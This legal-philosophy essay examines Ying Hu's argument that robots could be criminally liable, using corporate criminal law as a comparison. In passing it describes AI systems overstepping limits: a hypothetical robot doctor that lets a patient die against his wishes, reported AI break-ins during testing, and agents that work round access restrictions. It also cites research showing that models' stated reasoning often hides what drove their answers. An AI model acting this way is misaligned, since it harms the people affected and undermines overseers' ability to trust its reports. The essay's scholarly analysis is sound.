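# Ying Hu's comparison of robots with corporate defendants in "Robot Criminals"

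## How courts came to convict corporations, and why robots were compared with them

In *Robot Criminals* (2019), published in the *University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform*, Ying Hu asked whether a robot that harms a person could itself be guilty of a crime, apart from any guilt of the people who built, trained or owned it. Hu, a legal scholar, was on the law faculty of the National University of Singapore when she began publishing on the subject. She argues that a robot could be guilty, provided it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate the reasons for them.

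A year earlier, in *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited*, Hu (2018) had imagined a robot doctor that withholds resuscitation from a dying patient, John, against his wishes and his family's. Its software has weighed a 0.1 per cent chance of one more week of life, with a great deal of pain, against the three or more people whom John's organs could save. The family wants to know whether it can accuse the robot of criminal negligence or even murder. Lawyers tend to compare new things with familiar ones, so Hu compared robots with products, animals, corporations and human beings. The comparison with corporations is the interesting one here because courts already convict corporations, which have no human mind.

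That is odd given what a prosecutor normally has to prove. A crime has a conduct part, the actus reus, and usually a mental part, the mens rea, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. A nurse who injects poison from a vial that somebody else mislabelled has performed the act of killing without the mens rea of murder. A person is culpable for a wrong if they can properly be blamed for it, and having caused it is not enough. Even someone who acts intentionally may not be culpable. A cashier who empties the till for an armed robber means to do it and knows whose money it is, but hardly anyone would blame the cashier.

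### Guilt by way of employees and managers

Early English lawyers concluded that a corporation could not commit a crime because it had no body to act with and no mind to form an intention. Blackstone's *Commentaries* stated this rule, but added that a corporation's members could commit crimes. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court called the rule an "old and exploded doctrine".

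The published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. The railroad's traffic managers privately agreed to refund five cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping its sugar by water. The federal Elkins Act prohibited such rebates and provided that whatever a carrier's employee did within the scope of the job counted as the carrier's own act. The jury convicted the assistant traffic manager and the company. The court fined the manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $108,000, or $18,000 per count.

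The company's lawyers objected that the fine fell on innocent stockholders and that no board of directors could lawfully have authorised a crime. The Court replied by extending respondeat superior, a rule from the law of civil damages. Under that rule, an employer already had to pay for harm that an employee did in the course of the job and for the employer's benefit, even against express orders. The justices said that applying the rule to crime went "only a step farther". Since the managers had authority to set rates, their knowledge and purposes in doing so could count as the railroad's. The justices also gave the practical reason that rebates enriched the railroads, and prosecuting individuals alone had not stopped the rebates.

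The rule treats the traffic manager's mental state as the corporation's as well as his own, so the corporation needs no mind of its own. The US Supreme Court quoted a treatise which argued that a corporation able to level mountains and run trains can also intend to do so. Philosophers such as Peter French later built theories on that idea, but the result in the case does not depend on it.

English courts held corporations guilty less readily. For crimes that require mens rea, they developed the identification doctrine, under which a corporation is guilty only through senior people whose minds count as its own. *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, takes the doctrine from *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, reported in 1972, and a 2018 ruling in a case against Barclays. The prosecutor has to find someone who was the company's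 "directing mind and will", with full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at hand. A seat on the board is not enough on its own. Large companies divide authority among so many people that the test became very hard to meet. *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says courts have found that even chief executives had too little authority.

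Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes count as the organisation's, first for listed economic crimes committed from 26 December 2023. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has done the same for every offence. An organisation now commits a crime when a "senior manager" commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The term covers anyone, whatever their title, who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, notes that good compliance procedures are no defence. The company also doesn't have to gain anything from the crime. On Osborne Clarke's reading, a firm could be guilty of a fraud in which its own senior manager diverted its money.

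The identification doctrine still applies alongside the new rule, according to a briefing on Mondaq. It is hard to say how far the new rule reaches, since by July 2026 prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version. In the United States, respondeat superior covers the acts of any employee but requires some benefit to the employer, while section 250 covers only those of senior staff and requires no benefit.

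Both rules need a guilty individual in the right post. Some newer British offences instead make an organisation liable for inadequate precautions, though an individual must still have committed the underlying crime. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Similar offences cover the facilitation of tax evasion and, for large organisations since September 2025, fraud. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the prosecutor does not have to show that the company intended or knew of the underlying crime.

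### What the Bank of New England knew

In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took the idea of organisational fault further and also gave an account of what a corporation can know. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days, and wilful failure to do so was a crime. On thirty-one occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew cash at one branch by giving a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Each time, the teller handed over more than $10,000 in one lump sum. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

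The jury had to decide whether the bank knew that reports were due. The trial judge explained that the bank knew it if any one employee knew it within the scope of the job, which is ordinary respondeat superior. The judge added that the bank's knowledge was also the sum of what all its employees knew, so if employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. This is the doctrine of collective knowledge. Suppose a teller knows that $14,000 has just crossed the counter but believes that the rule applies cheque by cheque, while a clerk at head office understands the rule but has never heard of McDonough. Under the judge's instruction, the bank knows that a report is due even though neither employee does.

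The bank objected that the instruction allowed jurors to convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary". The judges reasoned that large companies divide their operations into compartments, and that a company cannot claim innocence just because no single employee had all the information.

The judge let jurors combine what different employees knew, but not what they intended. To find wilfulness, jurors had to find either an employee who wilfully failed to file or "flagrant organizational indifference" on the part of the bank. Such indifference could establish wilfulness even if no employee had acted wilfully. In judging it, jurors were to consider whether the bank had told its staff about the law, whether it checked that they complied, and how it carried out its stated policies.

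The jury convicted the bank on all thirty-one remaining counts and acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers whom prosecutors had charged with aiding the offence. Despite the acquittals, there was evidence of individual fault. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and about the duty to file, and a former teller testified that one of them had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Every branch manager and head teller had also received an internal memo with instructions to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. The jury could therefore have convicted the bank because of what one employee knew and chose to do, without combining what several employees knew. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell whether collective knowledge made the difference. The jury instruction is good evidence that an American court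 will allow a conviction based on employees' combined knowledge, but weaker evidence that a bank has been convicted on that basis alone.

### From corporations to robots

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), an article about whether an AI could serve as a trustee, Lawrence Solum used the corporation to show that a legal person need not be human. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, applied the comparison to criminal law. Giannini's doctoral thesis surveying the debate, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes how Hallevy thinks a machine can satisfy the mental part of a crime.

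Hallevy divides awareness into taking in facts through the senses and forming a general picture from them. A robot guard does both when it detects a movement, asks the figure to identify itself and compares the answer with its records. For intention, he relies on the presumption, which courts apply to people, that someone who foresees a result as highly probable and goes ahead intended that result. He applies it to a system that calculates that its conduct is highly likely to kill and acts on the calculation. The weak point is that the presumption assumes the defendant can have intentions. Courts use it to decide which intention a person had, and someone who doubts that robots can be guilty will not grant that a robot has any.

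Hallevy thinks the corporate precedent overcomes the remaining resistance to convicting machines. If criminal law requires only an act and a mental state, and the defendant need not be human, as corporate convictions show, he sees no good reason to exempt a machine that meets the requirements. In a 2010 article, he found no substantive legal difference between convicting corporations and convicting AI.

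Hu also wants to convict some robots, but she does not accept Hallevy's argument for doing so. According to Giannini, she complains that Hallevy neither describes in detail the kind of robot he has in mind nor explains why criminal law is the right tool for it. He appears to assume that if corporations can be liable, extending liability to robots needs little justification.

The complaint seems right. Corporate convictions answer the objection that a non-human defendant is absurd, but they don't show that any particular non-human thing ought to be a defendant. The justices in *New York Central* justified convicting the railroad on the grounds that it kept the profits of the crime and that punishing its staff had failed. A robot doctor keeps no profits, so convicting it would require some other reason, which may exist but has to be given. Not everyone agrees that courts should convict corporations,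 and if they should not, Hallevy's inference extends the mistake to robots. Hu therefore looks for grounds that concern robots directly, including the censure of wrongful conduct and relief for victims' emotional harm.

### What a robot would have to be able to do

Those grounds apply only to what Hu calls a smart robot. According to Giannini's account of the article, Hu sets three conditions.

A smart robot must have a moral algorithm, which is software able to make nontrivial moral decisions. These are choices between courses of action that ordinary members of society might consider right or wrong, such as whether to resuscitate someone, but not which corner of a room to vacuum first. Programmers might write all the moral rules in advance, or give the robot general principles and worked examples from which it derives further principles. They might also let it learn by trial and error.

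The robot must also be able to communicate its moral decisions to humans, including the alternatives it had and the weight it gave to each. The robot doctor would report the patient's 0.1 per cent chance of living another week, the expected pain and the three patients waiting for organs, and explain how it had balanced them.

The last condition is that people allow the robot to act on its surroundings without immediate human supervision. A robot doctor that runs a night ward alone meets this condition, but a surgical arm that moves only when a surgeon moves the controls does not, however sophisticated its software. Consciousness and feeling are not among the conditions.

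In a passage that Giannini quotes, Hu conceded in 2019 that the analysis "might be speculative in some respects", but thought it would help people decide whether and when to convict robots as the technology advanced. As of late 2026, the condition about supervision is the easiest to consider met, at least if a computer network counts as surroundings. AI agents now work through long software tasks, running programs and changing files, with nobody approving each step. The condition about moral decisions is arguably met too. An agent that runs into an access restriction halfway through a job has to stop or find a way round it, and people would call one of those right and the other wrong. But such an agent has no separate moral component that an investigator could take out and read, since the same trained network writes the code and makes the choice.

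The doubt is about communication. Current models will explain any decision at length, and in fluent moral language if asked, but the explanation may not give the reasons that produced the decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and, when a model changed its answer to match the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages should not be applied to the agents of 2026. The difficulty remains, however, because the explanation is itself an output of a trained system, and developers still have no dependable way to confirm that it matches what drove a given decision.

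Hu's condition concerns the reasons behind the robot's moral decisions. On a natural, strict reading, a plausible story composed afterwards would not meet it, and current agents have not been shown to be smart robots. Courts already deal with human defendants who give unreliable accounts of themselves. In the bank's case, the First Circuit observed that direct evidence can rarely prove wilfulness, and it relied on memos, manuals and staff testimony. A court could examine an AI agent in a similar way, through its logs and through repeated tests in which experts change one circumstance at a time and see whether the decision changes.

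## Hu's reasons for convicting a robot, and what corporate law lends them

Even if a robot met all of Hu's conditions, a court would need a reason to try it, since an owner can switch off or repair a dangerous machine without a verdict. Hu argues that a conviction could express censure and give victims some relief. It might also help investigators find the humans at fault and encourage people who deal with robots to police themselves. She gives little weight to deterring robots directly, which seems sensible because a developer can train a robot to obey the law without teaching it to fear a conviction.

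### Censure

A criminal conviction condemns the defendant, whereas a court can order a manufacturer to pay damages without condemning anyone. In Giannini's account of "Robot Criminals", Hu thinks this difference matters most when no human is at fault, because the community then cannot express its disapproval by convicting a person.

Corporate law supports Hu here. When people blame a company, they mean the company itself, not just its managers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The legal scholar Gregory Gilchrist argues that exempting corporations from conviction would make the law less legitimate, since people would see it failing to condemn what they condemn. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, oppose convicting machines, but they think that if this kind of argument works for corporations, it would be stronger for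 robots, because designers often make robots seem human on purpose.

Gilchrist's argument may not work for either companies or robots. A popular punishment can still be unjust, and Abbott and Sarch cite the philosopher David Lewis's point that if it is unjust for the public to demand blood, it is also unjust for the law to supply it. The argument also depends on how the public assigns blame, so Hu can apply it to robots only if people blame robots in roughly the way they blame companies. Evidence about companies can't show that they do.

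Part of the argument from censure doesn't depend on the comparison with corporations. If the robot doctor lets John die so that his organs can be used, his family may want an official statement that someone wronged him, which they wouldn't get from a finding that no human was negligent. A public inquiry could declare that his death should not have happened, but only a conviction would identify the robot as the wrongdoer. This reason for convicting a robot is therefore only as strong as Hu's separate argument that a robot can do wrong.

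### What victims would get from a conviction

Before Hu wrote, researchers had begun to study whether people blame robots. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, had 40 undergraduates each spend fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie wrongly scored each student's performance in a scavenger hunt, denying them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 26 students (65 per cent) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than a vending machine. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). The study is good evidence that people can blame a robot they have just met, but it is poor evidence that they would want one prosecuted,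 because it had few participants and little was at stake.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima and colleagues (2021) asked about punishment directly. They gave each of 3,315 US residents, recruited online, a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war, acting either under supervision or alone. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they rated them as barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for the humans).

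They also doubted that punishment would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants averaged −0.89 on whether punishing a machine would serve as retribution and −0.75 on whether it would deter the machine from offending again. They were mildly positive (0.55) about whether the machine would learn from its wrongdoing. The researchers repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244 people.

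These results support Hu's claim about censure better than her claim about relief. People can want to punish something without feeling better once it is punished, and those who expect no retribution from a punishment may not get much comfort from it. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of the field, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) found very little research on what the public wants done to an AI that causes harm. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whether the law punishes the AI or a human in its place. They also describe an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided a pot of money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own share to reduce the computer's, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

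In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam did measure satisfaction in a series of experiments. People judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt that less justice had been done than when they punished humans. Some of the later experiments repeated the result. This is a limited problem for Hu's argument, because she relies on robot convictions most heavily where no human is culpable. In those cases the alternative to punishing a robot is punishing nobody, and a weak sense of justice could still be better than none.

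A conviction might also take blame away from people who deserve it. In an experiment reported in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a human-like mind, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to give the company less. Hu insists that manufacturers, trainers and owners stay liable for their own crimes, but a trial that presents the robot as a wrongdoer with reasons of its own could still lead the public to blame them less.

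The British public currently seems ready to blame the company. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked who bore the most responsibility. Fifty-six per cent chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14 per cent chose individual researchers or engineers. We can't tell from the poll how many people would have picked the AI, because every answer YouGov reports, apart from "don't know", is a person or an organisation.

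Corporate law gives this reason almost no support. Even if victims feel vindicated when a court convicts an oil company, they may feel differently when it convicts a robot, and only research on robots can settle the question.

### Finding the humans at fault

The corporate example helps Hu most in arguing for the practical benefits of convicting a robot. She draws on the legal scholar Edward Diskant's work on corporate investigations. Because American prosecutors can threaten to convict a company for its employees' acts, the company has a strong reason to investigate itself and hand over evidence against the individuals responsible, in the hope of lenient treatment. Hu expects something similar with robots. As Giannini explains it, people who were not at fault would be inclined to cooperate with investigators, which would help identify those who were.

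Hu also compares the arrangement with frankpledge, a medieval English system that put men into groups, usually of about ten. If one committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a penalty, so each had a reason to watch the rest. Similarly, manufacturers and users who stood to lose a convicted robot would put safeguards in place beforehand.

Both comparisons depend on the penalty reaching people. Prosecutors can search a company's records, question its staff and threaten its money. A robot has logs, but it can't bargain with a prosecutor, so the pressure has to work through an owner or manufacturer who wants to keep it. Abbott and Sarch accept that it could, because destroying an AI would deprive its developers, owners or users of the income from it, giving them a reason to avoid building or using AIs that do serious harm. But if the threat works only because the manufacturer would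 lose something, prosecutors could threaten the manufacturer directly. Frankpledge also assumed that neighbours could watch one another. Abbott and Sarch note that thousands of people may collaborate informally on open-source software, and most of them couldn't police the others.

Hu also proposes a criminal code for robots, a minimum set of moral standards that society would decide on collectively. The code would put pressure on humans without any robot standing trial. According to Giannini, it would also provide a legal basis for convicting manufacturers and trainers who failed in their duty to prevent a robot from breaking the code. Hu thinks it could hold robots to higher standards than people, for instance by making robots liable for failing to help where a human would have no legal duty to. It would also have to cover choices that no human has faced, because robots can do things that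 are physically impossible for us. Giannini objects that it is hard to see how humans could be punished for behaviour they could not have conceived of, and says that Hu does not explain how the code would deal with these new moral questions.

### Whether convicting the makers would be enough

As Giannini reports, Hu gives two reasons why convicting a robot would not be redundant even if prosecutors can convict the people who built or trained it. One is that the humans would be guilty of something different. Convicting a trainer who recklessly failed to prevent a killing condemns that failure, but not the killing itself. This reasoning assumes that the robot's act was itself a wrong. When a dog kills a child and a court convicts the owner of negligence, few people feel that the law has left a second wrong uncondemned.

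Hu's other reply is that sometimes neither the manufacturers nor the trainers are at fault. She points to American cases in which courts held a corporation, but none of its human agents, liable for an offence. A responsibility gap is a case in which serious harm is done but no human is sufficiently at fault to be blamed for it. The lack of a human conviction doesn't prove that there was a responsibility gap. The jury that convicted the Bank of New England acquitted its head tellers, despite evidence against them.

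Two British cases from the 1980s show how hard it is to find a real gap. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer responsible for checking them had not made sure they were shut. The captain had no indicator on the bridge to show whether the doors were open, and managers ashore had dismissed requests for one. The official inquiry blamed several people by name and said the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

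Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit the crime but directed an acquittal, because the identification doctrine required a sufficiently senior culprit. Several people were plainly to blame, so the ferry case is not a responsibility gap in the strict sense. It is better evidence of a shortfall, in which the faults of individuals seem too small to account for 193 deaths and the organisation's failings seem to explain the rest. The case supports convicting companies on a broader basis than the identification doctrine allowed, but it supports convicting robots only if a robot can have failings that don't belong to the people around it.

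In the other case, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program for the first screening of its applicants. A member of staff had written it to reproduce the decisions of the school's human selectors, and it did so closely, marking down women and people with non-European names. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's official body against racial discrimination, found that the school had discriminated.

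The school's program didn't create a convincing responsibility gap either. Its bias came from the selectors whose decisions it copied, and the school could have checked the results, even if nobody intended a machine to discriminate and each later user could say that the program had made the ranking. The program was also far from being a smart robot, because it couldn't explain a moral decision to anyone.

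Abbott and Sarch invent a clearer example. Two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car. Their code interacts in a way that neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car begins to drive deliberately into people wearing striped shirts. Neither programmer intended this, knew of the risk or was careless, so neither is guilty of a crime. If that can happen, responsibility gaps are possible, though the example doesn't show how common they are.

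Abbott and Sarch also argue that a good legal system will leave some gaps on purpose. A determined investigator could trace most corporate disasters to momentary lapses of attention and small mistakes about priorities. Making every one of these a crime would be invasive, so the law ignores them, and the harm they jointly cause has no individual culprit. They think that this justifies convicting companies and could justify convicting AIs. They admit that philosophers dispute whether any blame is really missing in such cases. If each person has a good excuse, there may just be less blame to assign.

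### What would count as punishing a robot

Hu takes her definition of punishment from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Punishment must involve pain or something else normally considered unpleasant, and it must be imposed on an actual or supposed offender for an offence against legal rules. Human beings other than the offender must administer it intentionally, acting for an authority that the legal system has set up.

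Hu thinks a robot's sentence would easily satisfy every part of the definition of punishment except, perhaps, unpleasantness. She takes unpleasantness to require that ordinary members of the community regard the treatment as unpleasant, whether or not the robot suffers. Abbott and Sarch defend the same reading with the example of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, who wanted to go to prison for political reasons. They argue that prison was still a punishment for him because people normally consider it unpleasant. The example helps, but Breivik was capable of finding prison unpleasant, and a robot may not be.

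Hu proposes four penalties and gives a human equivalent for each. They also have rough counterparts in the treatment of companies.

| Hu's penalty | Her human equivalent | Nearest corporate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the robot | Death sentence | Dissolving the company |
| Destroying or rewriting its moral algorithm | Hospital order | Making the company reform its policies and procedures |
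| Preventing anyone from using the robot | Prison sentence | Suspending a licence or barring the company from public contracts |
| A fine paid from an insurance fund | Fine | A fine paid from the company's own assets |

Rewriting a robot's moral algorithm has the closest match in corporate law, where a court can also change how the defendant makes decisions. It would be harder with today's AI agents, which have no separate moral component to rewrite. If a thousand robots run the same software, destroying one leaves the moral algorithm that caused the harm running in the others.

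The fine is the punishment that fits a robot least well because a robot, unlike a company, has no assets to pay from. Lima and colleagues also found their participants firmly opposed to letting machines hold assets (−0.96 on a scale from −2 to 2). Hu therefore needs an insurance fund to pay the fine, and the people who contribute to it may have had nothing to do with the crime. Hart's definition requires punishment to fall on the offender, so it is doubtful whether a fine punishes the robot at all.

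Fines on companies also hurt innocent shareholders, as the railroad's lawyers complained in *New York Central*. Abbott and Sarch reply that most punishment harms innocent people, including the children of prisoners, and that courts should design sentences to limit the damage. This is a fair defence of corporate fines, but it works less well for the fund, because shareholders at least stood to profit from the company's conduct, while a contributor to the fund may have gained nothing from what the robot did.

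### Coherent but not justified

Abbott and Sarch ask whether any punishment would do enough good, whether it would respect the limits that justice sets, and whether it would be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. For them, the most important limits are that nobody should suffer more than they deserve and that the defendant must be capable of culpability.

They think punishing AI could pass the first two. It could deter the people who build, own and use AI, and reaffirm the rights of victims. They don't think it would be unfair to the AI, which on their view has no feelings or well-being to protect. To show that an AI could be culpable, they turn to corporations.

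The simplest method would be to treat a developer's or user's guilty mind as the AI's, as respondeat superior does for companies. They concede that this fails in the cases that matter most, where no human has a guilty mind. Legislators could instead create offences for AI that don't require a guilty mind. But they would still have to get round the rule that every crime involves a voluntary act, and convicting without fault might make convictions mean less.

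The method that resembles Hu's is to judge the AI by how it handles reasons. Suppose a company learns that waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water but carries on as before. Its conduct shows too little regard for the townspeople, whatever any one manager felt. An AI able to take account of human interests could show the same lack of regard by acting as if those interests hardly mattered. Abbott and Sarch claim only that the law could treat such an AI as culpable, while Hu claims that smart robots can be moral agents.

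Punishing AI fails on the third question. A court can convict only a legal person, so legislators would have to make AIs legal persons of some kind. Abbott and Sarch accept that this status could consist entirely of duties, but they expect rights to follow. The corporate example counts against Hu here, because two US Supreme Court decisions they cite, *Citizens United* (2010) and *Hobby Lobby* (2014), greatly expanded corporations' rights to political speech and religious exemption. They also worry that trying AIs in court would lead people to overestimate how human AIs are and trust them too much. Analyzing mens rea would need expert evidence and legal theory that did not yet exist.

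Abbott and Sarch would rather create new crimes of negligence for people who design, test or operate AI badly, and give each AI a "Responsible Person". For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person would have duties to supervise the AI and could be convicted for neglecting them. Changes to civil liability could cover much of the rest, perhaps with a compensation fund like the American one for vaccine injuries. Abbott and Sarch believe that convicting the Responsible Person would provide much of the expressive benefit of convicting the AI.

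That belief is open to doubt. A Responsible Person who did everything the law required can be convicted only if the law imposes liability without fault, and Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about that. Victims may also reject a substitute. Ungless and colleagues quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that people can't simply choose to take satisfaction from punishing something other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

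Still, Abbott and Sarch have the stronger argument about practical benefits. Duties on a named person would give that person a direct reason to keep records, install safeguards and cooperate with investigators, without creating a new kind of defendant. But such duties can't fully replace the censure of a robot's wrongdoing when every human took reasonable care. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch considered such cases too rare to justify the drawbacks of convicting a robot, but they accepted that the balance might change as AI did more.

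Hu's position has stayed broadly the same. The published summary of her chapter *Robot Criminal Liability* (2024), in a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction, sets the same conditions for liability. It repeats her arguments about censure, victims' emotional harm and identifying culpable humans, and still allows manufacturers, trainers and owners to be prosecuted.

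## How a corporation or a robot could intend, know and choose

Censuring a robot makes sense only if the robot itself did something wrong, and Hu considers several reasons why a robot might be unable to do wrong. It might be unable to act intentionally, or to know that what it does is wrong. Even if it could do both, it would still be acting on principles that other people gave it. According to Giannini, Hu's replies to the objections about intention and principles come from philosophers who defended the idea of corporate responsibility.

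### Acting for a reason

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained intentional action by its causes. If someone's desire for tea and belief that there is tea in the kitchen cause them to walk there, the walk is intentional. Hu takes the standard conception of action to be a causal one like this. On that conception, something with no capacity for mental states can't act at all, let alone commit a crime.

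John Searle gave a well-known argument that computers have no such states. He imagined himself in a closed room, knowing no Chinese, while people outside passed in questions written in Chinese. He would look up the shapes of the characters in a rulebook and pass back the characters it prescribed. With a good enough rulebook, his answers would look like a native speaker's, though he would understand none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Hakli and Mäkelä note in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that he wasn't writing about responsibility, but that others have since used his argument against robot responsibility. If the argument works, the robot doctor has no beliefs about John and no aim of saving the patients who need his organs. It processes symbols that people interpret as such beliefs and aims.

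Corporations, like robots, have no brains to hold beliefs. Peter French argued that they can still act intentionally because they have a corporate internal decision structure, his name for the roles, procedures and policies that turn individual acts into a corporation's decision. Suppose three directors vote to skip a safety inspection that would halt production at a chemical plant. One wants a bonus, another is afraid of the chairman and the third wants to go home. The directors followed the proper procedure, and skipping the inspection serves the company's policy of keeping the plant running. French would therefore say that the company skipped it intentionally, and for that reason, whatever each director privately wanted.

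According to Giannini, Hu applies this to robots by arguing that a smart robot has moral goals and policies, which represent the views of the people who trained it. Its moral algorithm serves the same function as a corporation's internal decision structure. When the robot follows the algorithm, it acts intentionally, because it acts for a reason and that reason causes the act.

In one respect, a robot fits French's theory better than a company does. Managers often ignore the organisation chart, so a company's official policy may have little to do with what it did. In a robot, the software that makes the choice also controls the movement. The policy a robot learned can still differ from the one its developer wrote down, but the learned policy causes the act.

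Searle could accept everything French says about companies, though, and still deny that a robot intends anything. French only had to explain how the decisions of directors, who understand what "inspection" means, could become the company's. A robot has no people inside it whose decisions could become its own.

Hu therefore needs a functional account of agency, which counts something as an agent by what it can do, whatever it is made of. Christian List defends one in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. On his account, an intentional agent has representations of how things are, has goals, and can act on both. He argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing beliefs and goals to them, and that this is a provisional reason to think they really have them. He also suggests that a corporation is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people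 instead of electronics.

The same reasoning applies to the robot doctor. Predicting how it would treat a patient with a 40 per cent chance of recovery requires knowing what it was trying to achieve and how it estimated the odds. Criminal courts mostly need intention to separate deliberate harm from accidents, and a functional account can do that for a robot even if, as a follower of Searle could object, being useful doesn't make the account literally true. With it, a court can distinguish a robot that withholds resuscitation because its algorithm ranked that option highest from one whose arm jammed.

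That distinction also helps with Giannini's objection that Hu doesn't address the view, held by many criminal lawyers, that whether conduct is voluntary has little or nothing to do with mens rea. A driver who has a seizure and hits a pedestrian hasn't acted voluntarily, so the court never considers what the driver intended. Hu could say that a robot's movement is voluntary when its decision-making software selected it, but legislators would have to adopt that definition, since French's theory doesn't supply one.

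### Knowing that the act is wrong

Many animals have intentional agency in List's sense, including the tiger in Hu's example. A tiger can set out to kill a person and succeed, but we don't blame it, because it can't understand that killing people is wrong. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) similarly argue that robots cannot see themselves as morally responsible agents. Hu objects that they consider only robots that already exist.

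Criminal law has a test of this kind for human defendants, the M'Naghten rule, named after Daniel M'Naghten, who shot the prime minister's secretary in London in 1843. Defendants are not guilty by reason of insanity if a disease of the mind prevented them from knowing what they were doing, or from knowing that it was wrong.

Hu replies that a smart robot has learned the difference. According to Giannini, Hu argues that people who know society's moral values train the robot's moral algorithm, which makes the robot a member of our moral community. If it then commits a moral wrong, it does so intentionally.

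This argument is too quick, because people who know the law also train police dogs, and the dogs don't learn any law. The training matters only for what it enables the trainee to do. List offers a better standard, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent is "conversable" if we can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and it can give reasons in return. A tiger doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can argue it out of an attack. A company with a working ethics committee can change course when someone shows it that a plan is wrong. A robot doctor might do the same if John's family pointed out that he had never agreed to die so that his organs could be used.

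A company may be conversable only because its members are, and a robot has no members. List accepts that this could be an obstacle to designing a conversable AI, but he thinks different mechanisms could produce the same ability. Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Hakli and Mäkelä describe, would disagree, because he thinks understanding morality requires having feelings and understanding when they are appropriate. If he is right, arguing about morality with an unfeeling robot would never show that it understood what it was saying.

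Hu's answer also has trouble explaining how a well-taught robot would knowingly do wrong. If the trainers taught the robot doctor that saving three lives outweighs a patient's refusal, it withheld treatment because it had learned the wrong norm, and the fault seems to be the trainers'. If they taught it correctly, it is unclear why it let John die.

A person can know that others condemn an act and still think it right. A doctor who killed one patient to save three would be guilty of murder, even if the doctor sincerely believed the killing was right. English courts take "wrong" in the M'Naghten rule on insanity to mean contrary to law, so the doctor's private morality would be no defence. A robot could be in the same position if it represented society's rules separately from its own ranking of the options, and acted on the ranking when the two conflicted. Hu's argument works best for a robot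 of this kind, because a robot that has only the ranking can make moral mistakes but can't knowingly defy anyone's standards.

Even a robot that passed the M'Naghten test might not be culpable. Courts presume that human defendants are sane and responsible, and use the test to decide when to excuse them. A language model that correctly recites the criminal code knows in some sense what the law forbids, but nobody has established that the same presumption should apply to it.

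### Acting on other people's principles

Some philosophers would say that a robot isn't responsible even if it knows right from wrong, because its makers and trainers chose its principles. Hu attributes this objection to a Kantian idea of autonomy, on which a moral agent must be the author of its own desires. She prefers Christian List and Philip Pettit's account in *Group Agency* (2011), on which an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions. It must face a normatively significant choice, meaning one between options that are right or wrong, good or bad. It must be able to understand the choice and get the information needed to judge it. It must also have the control needed to choose between the options.

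List and Pettit think groups can meet these conditions, and they use voting to show how a group can hold views of its own. Suppose three managers must decide whether a pipeline is corroded (P) and whether a leak would reach a river (Q). Company policy is to close the pipeline if both are true. The managers vote on P and Q separately, and the company uses the results to decide whether to close the pipeline.

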